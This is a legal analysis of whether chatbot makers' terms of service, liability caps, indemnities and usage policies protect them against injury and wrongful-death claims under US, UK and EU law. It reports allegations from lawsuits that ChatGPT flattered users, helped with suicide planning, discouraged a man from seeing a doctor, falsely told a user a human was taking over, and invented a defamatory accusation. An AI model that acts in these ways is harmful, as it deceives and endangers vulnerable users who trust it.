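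Few chatbot claims will fit this rule easily. Evidence that a company deliberately made its model warm and agreeable would not by itself show that it intended to injure anyone. The court also assumed, without deciding, that VanLaw's alleged conduct was wilful, so it gave little guidance on borderline cases. Families are more likely to allege negligence, and the decision leaves *Tunkl* in place for those claims. A cap on damages for ordinary negligence may be valid if the service does not affect the public interest. The court discussed two earlier appeal decisions that had upheld such limits. Both were disputes between businesses over money, one involving a study of food-disinfection equipment and the other an oil well.

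The opinion does help consumers in one respect. According to its review of the authorities, courts generally treat caps and full releases alike. If an injured person loses $1 million, a $100 cap limits recovery to one ten-thousandth of the loss. A judge who would refuse to enforce a full release on those facts has little reason to enforce the cap.

Section 1668 also invalidates clauses that limit liability for a "violation of law", and a claimant who relies on that phrase does not need to use the six factors or prove gross negligence. Courts have relied on the phrase to strike down a clause that stopped a health plan from recovering any damages for breaches of a welfare statute, and another that shielded landlords who had not disclosed asbestos. A family that proves a chatbot company broke a safety statute, even carelessly, could therefore defeat a cap on that claim. Some of the coordinated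 cases cite the ban on aiding suicide, but a violation of that ban is hard to prove because it requires a deliberate act. A newer law that requires chatbot companies to take specific precautions would be easier to use.

### Why disclaimers fail against product claims

These limits all leave companies some room to contract out of liability for ordinary negligence. A claim that a defective product injured someone is much harder to waive, for reasons that go back to mid-century disputes about cars.

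In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a man bought a new car made by Chrysler, and the steering failed soon afterwards while his wife, Helen, was driving. The contract limited the manufacturer's obligation to replacing defective parts and disclaimed every other warranty. The New Jersey Supreme Court held the disclaimer void. Most of the American car industry used the same form, so buyers could not get better terms elsewhere. The court also allowed Helen to sue, although she had signed nothing.

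*Henningsen* was about a warranty, which is a kind of promise. Four years later, in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.*, the California Supreme Court considered a dealer who had limited his contractual liability in a similar way. Chester Vandermark and his sister were badly hurt when he lost control of his new car on a motorway and hit a lamp post. The court held the dealer strictly liable and called the contractual limit "immaterial". Strict liability comes from selling a defective product to the public, so the seller's contract with one buyer has no effect on it.

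The American Law Institute adopted this position in section 18 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), under which disclaimers, waivers and similar terms do not bar or reduce a valid claim for injury from a new product. The Institute's commentary leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could trade away some liability for a benefit, but that does not describe someone clicking through a sign-up page.

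The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, has a similar effect through contract law. Section 2-719(3) makes it presumptively unconscionable to limit damages for personal injury caused by consumer goods. Under California's version, the seller must prove that such a limit is fair, whereas the customer would usually have to prove that it is unfair.

Whether a release protects a company can depend on whether the injured person sues for negligence or product liability. In *Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993), a skier had rented equipment under an agreement that released the shop from liability, and said he was hurt because the bindings did not let go. The California Court of Appeal enforced the release against his negligence claim but not against his strict product liability claim.

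### Whether a chatbot is a product

A company benefits if a court treats its chatbot as a service rather than a product, because the claimant then has to prove carelessness and the company can try to enforce its waiver. If the court treats the chatbot as a product, the claimant can win without proving carelessness, and clauses that put the risk on the user are of little use against that claim.

Product liability has traditionally covered tangible things. When a transaction combines an object with a service, California courts ask what the customer was mainly paying for. In *Ontiveros v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2008), a gym member could not bring a strict liability claim over an exercise machine because she had joined to use the gym, not to acquire equipment. A chatbot company can make the same argument about a subscription, since the user exchanges messages with the model but receives no copy of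 it.

Character Technologies argued in Megan Garcia's case that its app was a service. The judge looked past that label because Garcia blamed the app's design, and reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe courts as increasingly willing to look past the service label.

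According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), this focus on design came from federal litigation over social media addiction. The judge refused to classify a whole platform as either a product or a service, and instead asked whether each of its features worked like a familiar product. Under this approach, a weak age check or a missing parental control could be a defect, but not an upsetting post.

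Chatbots make that line harder to draw. A social media company can say that its users write the posts and its engineers build the feed, but a chatbot's maker trains the system that produces the words. The petition in the coordinated ChatGPT cases attributes harm to a memory that stores personal details and to a tendency to flatter. The memory looks like a product feature. The flattery is also part of the design, because training produces it, but it consists entirely of things the chatbot says. Companies will call it expression, and a court that agreed could reject the central allegations in many claims while leaving those about age checks.

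California's trial courts have disagreed about whether to allow product liability claims over other software. In autumn 2023, a San Diego judge in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* let a claim proceed on the bare allegation that the Uber app is a product, and left proof for later. That same autumn, the Los Angeles judge overseeing the state's social media cases rejected the product liability claims but allowed negligence claims. Neither ruling binds other judges.

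The Los Angeles plaintiffs did not need the label to win. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. Chatbot plaintiffs could also claim negligent design, but an adult would have to overcome the waiver in the terms by relying on *Tunkl* or proving gross negligence.

Google and OpenAI have both contested product liability claims over their chatbots. O'Brien (2026) reports that Joel Gavalas sued Google in March over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, who the suit alleges had developed delusions in conversation with Google's Gemini chatbot. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) summarises Google's response that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable targets for product claims. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts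 ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI told a Florida federal court in October that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

As of early December 2026, no appeal court appears to have ruled on the question for a chatbot. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope". His caution is reasonable, because her case settled before anyone appealed the ruling. The feature-by-feature approach still seems more likely to last than a blanket answer, because it lets a judge rule on a missing safeguard without ruling on everything the chatbot wrote.

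### Families who never signed

When a chatbot user dies, the people who sue have often never accepted the terms. A survival action is subject to any limits the user agreed to, but a wrongful-death claim belongs to the heirs, so it seems that a waiver by the user cannot affect it.

A release can still defeat a claim that the signer had no power to waive. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a scuba student signed a release before a course and drowned during it, and his parents sued. The Court of Appeal agreed that he could not sign away his parents' claim. But it held that he had expressly accepted the risk of the instructors' negligence, so they owed him no duty to avoid it. The parents' claim failed because it depended on a breach of that duty.

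A chatbot company could make the same argument against an adult user's family, but the family would have several answers. *Madison* applies only if the release is valid, so it does not protect the company where *Tunkl* invalidates the release or where the company was grossly negligent. It also does not help the company against a strict product liability claim. Its reasoning fits a full release better than a cap, because someone who agrees to accept at most $100 has not agreed that the company owes him no care. And if a minor's parents cancel the terms, as the Raines probably can, the company can no longer rely on those terms to show that the user accepted the risk.

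### Strangers whom a user harms

A company cannot use its terms to make this argument against a stranger, who did not accept any risk. The clearest example is Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after his conversations with ChatGPT. Courthouse News reports that her estate and her son's have brought the same claims against OpenAI, including strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI can try to enforce its terms only against his estate, so the two estates' claims could have different limits even though they concern the same conversations.

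A cap on damages would also be irrelevant when a stranger wants a court order instead of money. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the man's account locked and give her lawyers his chat logs.

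Many people whom a chatbot user might injure have accounts of their own, and a company might argue that they accepted its terms by signing up. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, when a widower sued over his wife's death after a meal at a restaurant in its Florida resort. The company asked for arbitration partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service, but withdrew the request after a public outcry. A court would have good reason to reject the argument in a chatbot case, since a person's agreement about her own use of ChatGPT has little bearing on what another user may do to her with its help.

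### What an indemnity would do

An indemnity can make the user pay for a stranger's claim. Suppose a Claude user attacks a neighbour, and the neighbour wins $500,000 from Anthropic. The neighbour never agreed to a liability cap, so Anthropic has to pay. But the user promised to cover losses related to his use of the service, so Anthropic could demand the $500,000 and its legal fees from him. OpenAI's consumer terms contain no such promise. OpenAI could still ask a court to make the attacker pay for his share of the blame, but not for OpenAI's share.

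The effect is stranger when the user has died. If his parents win damages for their own loss, the company could claim the same sum from his estate, which they may inherit. That claim could use up an estate worth $30,000. Damages in a survival action go to the estate itself, so the company might try to cancel them out completely. Katie Janeway's mother signed a form containing a promise of this kind. Read literally, it would have required her to reimburse the city for whatever she and her husband recovered over their daughter's death.

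Courts have several ways to prevent this. California judges normally require very clear wording before they make one party pay for another's active negligence. Section 1668 covers contracts that exempt someone "indirectly", and in the barbecue-sauce case the court read that word to include creative provisions with the same effect as a release. If a company cannot make a user give up a claim for gross negligence, it should not be able to make him repay the damages he wins. A minor can cancel the promise to pay along with the rest of the terms.

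Even a valid indemnity is worth only what the person who gave it can pay. Few individuals could cover a wrongful-death verdict, and household insurance generally excludes deliberate violence. The main practical effect of a consumer indemnity may be to frighten a family out of suing. The indemnity OpenAI gets from businesses is different, because a business may have assets, insurance and lawyers who read the contract. If a teenager is hurt while using a homework app built on OpenAI's model, the family may recover from OpenAI, and OpenAI may then recover the money from the company that made the app.

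## Rule-breaking as misuse, shared fault or ignored warning

A company that cannot rely on its waiver can still raise defences in tort. It may argue that the user misused the product, was careless about their own safety, or knowingly accepted the danger. It may also argue that a later act, such as a suicide or a crime, was the real cause. Each defence has its own requirements, and proof that the user broke a written rule rarely meets them.

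### When misuse excuses the maker

People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so if a chair collapses under someone doing this, its maker can't escape liability by saying that chairs are for sitting on. Lawyers call this *foreseeable misuse*, meaning use against instructions that a maker should expect and design for. Under California's standard jury instruction, a maker that pleads misuse must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. A chatbot company that pleads misuse therefore has to prove both what the user did and that a company in its position had no reason to expect it. Showing that the user broke a usage policy helps prove only what the user did.

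Showing that a use was rare isn't enough to establish misuse, since a maker can have good reason to expect a use that most customers never attempt. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that Perplexity asked a court to throw out a copyright claim because it resulted from "atypical usage". In an injury case, that description would leave open the main question of whether the maker had reason to expect the use.

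### Whether a ban shows that the company expected the use

The usage policy may even count against the company that wrote it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A company that bans a use expects some people to try it.
2. A maker must take reasonable steps to design against misuse that it should expect.
3. The company therefore had to take reasonable steps against the use it banned, and cannot excuse itself by calling that use unforeseeable.

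The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a ban shows only that somebody at the company thought of the use, and they may not have expected it to happen. Some policies list dozens of prohibited uses, and a lawyer may add one merely because a competitor has. Evidence of how often users do something is much stronger.

OpenAI has published such evidence about suicide. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applies that rate to more than 800 million weekly users and gets about 1.2 million people. It is hard to describe something that so many people do in a week as highly extraordinary, although these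 conversations are, as OpenAI says, extremely rare as a proportion. Similarly, a car maker couldn't call a crash unforeseeable because nearly all journeys end safely.

The estimate is limited evidence. OpenAI warned that the figure might change materially as its methods improved, and that a system built to catch most of these conversations will also flag some harmless ones. The figure does not count people whom ChatGPT harmed or people who broke a rule. It also came out six months after Adam Raine died, so it does not prove what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT. His parents will have more direct evidence if they can prove that OpenAI's system flagged his own messages. But the legal test also covers what a maker should have known, and a company with that many users could have looked for the pattern earlier.

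Companies will rely on the word "reasonable" in the second premise, and no court requires a product that nobody can misuse. The conclusion defeats the claim that the misuse was unforeseeable, but it does not establish that the design was defective. In California, a claimant can establish a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Alternatively, if the claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant to identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted.

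A company might object that under this argument it is punished for writing rules and so has a reason to write fewer. That incentive is probably weak. If the company deleted its ban on self-harm, suicidal users would be no harder to foresee, because it would still have its monitoring data. It also could no longer say that it had told people not to do this.

The same reasoning applies to minimum ages. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), young people suing social media companies alleged that the companies let users state their own age, so children under 13 could easily open accounts. If they prove this, a company will find it difficult to say that it didn't expect any children.

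### Forbidding and warning as reasonable care

The company's best reply is that a ban and a warning are what a careful company would provide. It expected some people to misuse the product, told them not to, trained the model to refuse, and watched for violations. A claimant who calls this careless needs to say what else the company should have done.

OpenAI can point to its October 2025 update, for which it consulted more than 170 clinicians and taught the model to recognise distress and direct people towards professional help. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards in conversations about self-harm and suicide had become 65 per cent less frequent. In OpenAI's tests on 630 difficult conversations about these subjects, clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model in the San Francisco cases.

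Families can use the same results to argue that if the newer model gives half as many bad answers, a safer design was possible. OpenAI would respond that the improvement came after the deaths and that the law judges a product by what was feasible at the time. It could add that the clinicians who rated the answers agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the right reply to a suicidal user is not always obvious.

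A seller who took reasonable care is not liable for negligence. In a strict product liability claim, the jury examines the product itself, and the effect of a warning on such claims has changed. Under the American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement, a seller who gave a warning could assume that the customer would follow it, and a product that was safe if the customer did so was not defective.

The Institute reversed this in its 1998 Restatement on product liability. Under comment l to section 2, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so, and cannot rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the danger in place. This is because a warning may not reach the product's users, and those it does reach may be inattentive or have too little motivation to obey it. If no reasonable alternative design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

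The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker thrown into the air by an explosion. The tyre exploded and injured him. He argued that a different design for the tyre's inner edge would have prevented the explosion, and did not criticise the label. The court upheld the verdict in his favour. The Restatement does not bind courts, and some still follow the older rule, but *Martinez* shows that a user who ignores a clear and accurate warning can win.

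Comment l's reasons for distrusting warnings all apply to a chatbot's usage policy. Few users open it, and a person in a suicidal crisis has little motivation to obey a rule meant to protect their life. Whether a better design was available is a harder question. In the case over 23-year-old Zane Shamblin's death, the plaintiffs propose that ChatGPT should refuse and end conversations about self-harm, and do more to connect people in crisis with help, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). OpenAI could argue that ending the conversation would abandon a suicidal person when they most need help. A jury might accept that argument and still find that the model should never help with a suicide method or note.

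The Shamblin complaint also alleges that ChatGPT displayed a message saying it was handing the conversation to a human, but that no human took over. If so, the safety message was itself dangerous, because someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Disclaimers did help OpenAI in a defamation case in Georgia. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It accurately summarised passages that he pasted in, but when he gave it a link to the document, it replied that it could not open the link. After he tried twice more, it produced a summary that falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT also told Riehl that its information ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. Riehl soon worked out that the accusation was invented,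 but Walters still sued OpenAI.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 on three separate grounds, which Goldman sets out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, she held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently and did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Cason rejected his argument that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would make mistakes, because under that standard no developer could operate one, however careful. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

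Walters was not a party to Riehl's conversation, but the disclaimers still defeated his defamation claim. OpenAI did not need a contract with him, because defamation depends on what a reader understands a statement to mean. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the ruling encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what a chatbot tells them.

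An injury claim depends on what happened to someone, and a person who has read that ChatGPT makes mistakes may still trust it and get hurt. For example, Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT drew up a recovery plan for a man's nervous-system disorder and convinced him that seeing a doctor was unnecessary and might even kill him. Riehl doubted ChatGPT's output and checked it, but if the complaint is accurate, this man believed what he read, and it discouraged him from making the check that OpenAI's terms require.

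Two further points limit the ruling. Some of the most important warnings appeared in the conversation itself, when Riehl needed them, and a link to the terms would not have warned him as effectively. Cason also relied on industry standards, but Goldman notes that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, more or less sets them.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A car crash case better shows how a jury might divide the blame. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was travelling at 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend,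 Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

Tesla's owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and similar roads, and for a fully attentive driver. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car nevertheless let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had cut out 23 times because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse without significantly restricting him. The Raines allege something similar about OpenAI's monitoring.

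Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee was solely to blame. He had admitted that he was responsible for driving safely. Bloom refused because an injury can have more than one cause and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design led drivers to pay less attention. Tesla's expert had conceded that the company could have confined Autopilot to the roads it was meant for.

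Bloom also examined Tesla's warnings. The screen displayed messages telling McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but they did not mention the risk of injury or death. She held that they were closer to instructions than warnings. The manual described the danger, but McGee had not read it. In Florida, a person who ignores a warning usually can't complain about its wording. Bloom let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs had evidence that the electronic manual was hard to reach, so a jury might find Tesla responsible for his failure to read it.

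A usage policy has both weaknesses. It is behind a link, and under Bloom's reasoning its ban on promoting self-harm is an instruction rather than a warning, because users cannot learn from it that a long conversation with a chatbot could make a crisis worse.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. CarComplaints' report *Benavides v. Tesla* puts the award against Tesla at $242.57 million. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages, which Tesla alone had to pay. The remaining $42.57 million was Tesla's 33 per cent share of the $129 million in compensation. Assigning McGee most of the fault therefore reduced what Tesla owed by $86.43 million, but Tesla still owed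 far more than the $60 million for which it could reportedly have settled, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) repeated that McGee was the sole cause and that the company had given extensive warnings. It also asked Bloom to limit punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation Tesla owed. Electrek reports that she upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026 and that Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. That court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

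Several business groups support Tesla's appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because a reckless person can misuse it. It says that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that extra safety features have drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for every possible hazard will sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause a collision. The brief also argues that companies will add fewer safety features if juries penalise them for adding one without adding others.

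The Chamber's argument about the downsides of safeguards applies to chatbots too. A model that treats every sad message as an emergency will drive away people who only want to talk, and some of them may have nobody else. But the argument is weaker where a company already has the safeguard and chooses not to use it. Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, and a company whose software has flagged a user many times has already done the difficult work of detecting a problem.

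### The user's share of the blame

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong, so their case is closer to the claim over Suzanne Adams, whom a ChatGPT user killed, than to the Raines' claim. When the injured person is the user, their share of the fault reduces their compensation. According to Marquette University Law School, a driver who was 67 per cent to blame would have recovered nothing in most states, because they bar claimants whose share of the fault is about half or more. California has no such bar, so the driver could still recover 33 per cent of his loss there. In the first Autopilot trial over a fatal crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla completely, according to the school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

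To reduce damages in this way, the company must prove that the user failed to take reasonable care for their own safety and that this failure was a substantial factor in the injury. California has applied the rule to strict product liability since *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978), so a family cannot avoid the reduction by blaming the chatbot's design. The rule also covers foreseeable misuse, so a jury may decide that OpenAI should have expected someone to disguise a question about suicide and still put part of the blame on the person who did it.

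Breaking a usage policy is weak evidence of carelessness. The doctrine of negligence per se applies to breaches of protective statutes, not of a company's private rules, and a user who never saw a rule was not careless merely because they broke it. To show carelessness, the company needs evidence from the conversation itself.

A suicide also raises the question of whether the jury should consider the user's fault at all. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient in a New Jersey hospital jumped from a window after taking an overdose. The state's Supreme Court would not let the defendants blame her for jumping, because their duty of care included preventing her from harming herself. A family could argue that a company takes on a similar duty when it monitors conversations for suicide risk. The company would answer that a hospital has physical charge of its patients, whereas a chatbot user can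 be anywhere.

Juries judge a child's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Courts in California and many other states treat children under about five as incapable of negligence. But teenagers have to meet the adult standard when they take part in dangerous activities that are normally for adults, such as driving. A company that restricts its chatbot to adults might try to use this exception, but typing messages is hardly comparable to driving, and OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13.

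A 16-year-old can therefore bear some of the blame, although a jury should expect less of him than of an adult. If the evidence shows that he knew what a safeguard was for and lied to get past it, his share of the blame could be substantial. An adult with a mental illness may get less allowance than a child, because courts disagree about how much to consider illness when judging a claimant's fault.

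OpenAI could also ask the jury to blame other people. In a wrongful-death claim, a parent's failure to supervise a child can reduce that parent's compensation. Friends are harder to blame because people usually have no legal duty to intervene when someone confides in them, and a jury can't assign fault to a person who did nothing legally wrong.

### Accepting a known danger

Even without a release, a company can plead assumption of risk. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a woman who hurt her hand playing touch football sued another player. The California Supreme Court rejected her claim and distinguished two situations that courts had often confused. Players owe one another no duty to remove risks that are part of the game. But if a defendant breaches a duty and the claimant knowingly faces the resulting danger, the jury should reduce the damages under comparative fault.

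The rule about games is a complete defence, and a chatbot company would like to use it. The company would have to show that the danger was inherent in the activity, so that removing it would change the activity itself. Occasional factual errors may meet that test with today's models, but help with a suicide does not, because a chatbot that never gives such help can still assist with homework.

The other version requires proof that the user actually knew of and understood the particular danger. Breaking a rule does not prove this unless the user read the rule and it described the danger.

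The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida cited the 2025 ruling in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies for the rule that, in Florida, a claimant who knew a product's risks cannot show that a missing warning caused the injury. A company will therefore try to define the risk as broadly as possible. Tesla said that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Judge Bloom answered that the proper question was whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a crash. Similarly, the relevant danger with a chatbot is that weeks of conversation might make someone more likely to attempt suicide. Few users would have known of that danger in 2024, although everyone knows that suicide is fatal.

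### Suicide and crime as superseding causes

A *superseding cause* is a later event so independent or unexpected that a court no longer holds the defendant responsible for the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they regarded it as a free and deliberate act. They made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a hospital or jail does, or had caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse. California's Court of Appeal adopted a version of the second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). It also held that a defendant who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide.

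The plaintiffs in the chatbot cases would argue that the product created or deepened the crisis, which could bring them within that exception. They would need psychiatric evidence. Whether the user broke a usage rule is almost irrelevant here, since breaking a ban on self-harm does not show that the user was acting freely.

Two California decisions from 1988 favour the company. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal 24-year-old had no legal duty to refer him to a professional, fearing that such a duty would discourage people from offering help. In *McCollum v. CBS*, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's music had led a 19-year-old to kill himself. The court held that Osbourne and his record company could not have foreseen the suicide, and that the First Amendment protected the songs.

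Neither decision fits a chatbot exactly. Osbourne recorded the same songs for everyone and could not tell who was listening, whereas a chatbot responds to one person and may have just been given that person's suicide plan. *Nally* was about a failure to refer someone for help, so it gives less protection to a company whose product allegedly helped to plan the death. A company would be closer to the pastors' position if its chatbot had only exchanged messages with the user and failed to detect the warning signs.

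Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant who blames someone else's later crime must prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that somebody would be likely to use the situation to commit that type of act. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, but that argument concerns one particular attack. In California, OpenAI would also need to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen that type of crime, and a policy that bans planning violence would make this harder to show.

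Whether a company encouraged dangerous behaviour can matter more than whether it foresaw the details. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable even though the teenagers had broken traffic laws, because the danger of reckless driving by young listeners was what made the contest careless. The victim of a violent chatbot user could rely on *Weirum* if the transcripts show that the model encouraged the violence. The case would be much less useful if the model only supplied facts that anyone could find in a library.

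### What each defence would do to a $10 million loss

Suppose a jury values the loss from a death at $10 million and finds a chatbot's maker liable. The user had a free account. Assume a single claim, no punitive damages, and nobody to blame except the company and the user.

| Outcome | Company pays | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The user signed a valid release that covers the claim | $0 | 0% |
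| The $100 liability cap is valid | $100 | 0.001% |
| The waiver and cap fail, and the user was 30% at fault | $7,000,000 | 70% |
| No defence succeeds | $10,000,000 | 100% |

The contract defences can save the company far more than the user's fault can, which explains why it pleads them even when they are likely to fail. If the cap is valid, the user's fault makes no practical difference, because 70 per cent of the loss is still far more than $100. If the user was a minor and his parents cancel the contract, the lower half of the table applies, and the jury's view of his conduct makes a difference of $3 million.

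The result also depends on the state. If the jury puts 60 per cent of the blame on the user, the company would pay $4 million in California and nothing in most other states. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still follow an older rule, under which putting even 30 per cent of the blame on the user would normally defeat a negligence claim.

The calculation is more complicated in California if someone else was also to blame. Each wrongdoer pays only its own percentage of non-financial losses, such as the loss of a son's companionship, but may have to pay all the financial losses left after subtracting the user's share. Suppose the $10 million consists of $2 million in financial losses and $8 million in non-financial losses, and the jury blames the company for 50 per cent, the user for 30 per cent and a third person for 20 per cent. The company could owe $1.4 million for the financial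 losses and $4 million for the non-financial losses, or $5.4 million in total.

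## Legislation and consumer-protection law

An American court might enforce the liability release or cap in a chatbot's terms even after a death, but a British court could not in a negligence case, because Parliament has banned such clauses. The ban applies regardless of how essential the service was or how the sign-up page looked.

### Britain's ban on waivers for injury

English judges once enforced terms that customers had almost no chance of reading. In *Thompson v London, Midland and Scottish Railway* (1930), a woman who could not read was hurt getting off a train. Her ticket referred to conditions in the company's timetable, which cost sixpence, and one of them excluded liability for injury. The Court of Appeal ruled that this condition bound her.

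Section 2(1) of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops businesses in England from using a contract term or notice to exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. Scotland has a parallel provision. Since 2015 the Act has mainly governed dealings between businesses, and section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies the same rule to consumers. The rule applies even if the term was clear and the user ticked a box to accept it, and it covers caps on liability as well as full releases.

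Section 65 defines personal injury to include any impairment of a person's mental condition, so it covers a user who develops psychosis. Under the same section, agreeing to an exclusion, or knowing about it, does not by itself count as accepting the risk. This rules out the reasoning in the Californian scuba case, where the court treated a student's release as acceptance of the danger. A company can't avoid the Act by choosing Californian law if the contract has a close connection with the United Kingdom.

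The ban does not make anyone liable, so a family must still prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. The company can still argue that the user was partly to blame. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products and forbids excluding that liability by contract, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers software that people use online. The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

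### Unfair terms and defective products in the European Union

Under the European Union's Directive 93/13 on unfair terms in consumer contracts, a term that was not individually negotiated does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's disadvantage. An annex lists examples of terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude or limit a business's liability when its act or omission kills or injures a consumer (point 1(a)). The list is only indicative, so such terms are not automatically void throughout the Union, but some countries have gone further. Germany's Civil Code, for example, bans standard terms that exclude liability for negligent injury.

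The EU Court of Justice requires national judges to look for unfair terms even if the consumer has not complained about them. Judges generally may not replace an unfair term with a milder one, so a company that caps its liability at $100 cannot count on a court to raise the cap to a reasonable amount.

The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products already prevented makers from excluding their liability by contract, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It also covers free products if a business supplies them commercially.

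Information, however, is not a product, and that rule may become the main point of dispute over chatbots. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a reader suffered a toxic reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The writer had meant minutes. The Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company can compare a dangerous answer to the newspaper's advice. A claimant can reply that the software itself generated the answer and cite the directive's preamble, under which a manufacturer whose product is designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" for the harm it causes.

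Several other parts of the directive bear on the defences that companies have raised in America:

- *Psychological injury* counts if it is medically recognised and certified and affects the victim's general state of health. A diagnosed psychosis would probably qualify, but ordinary distress would not.
- *Warnings* cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker must allow for foreseeable misuse, including the predictable behaviour of children.
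- *Contract terms* cannot exclude or limit liability to the injured person, under Article 15. National law can't set a ceiling on it either.
- *The victim's own fault* can reduce the compensation or remove it entirely, under Article 13. The preamble gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install a safety update.

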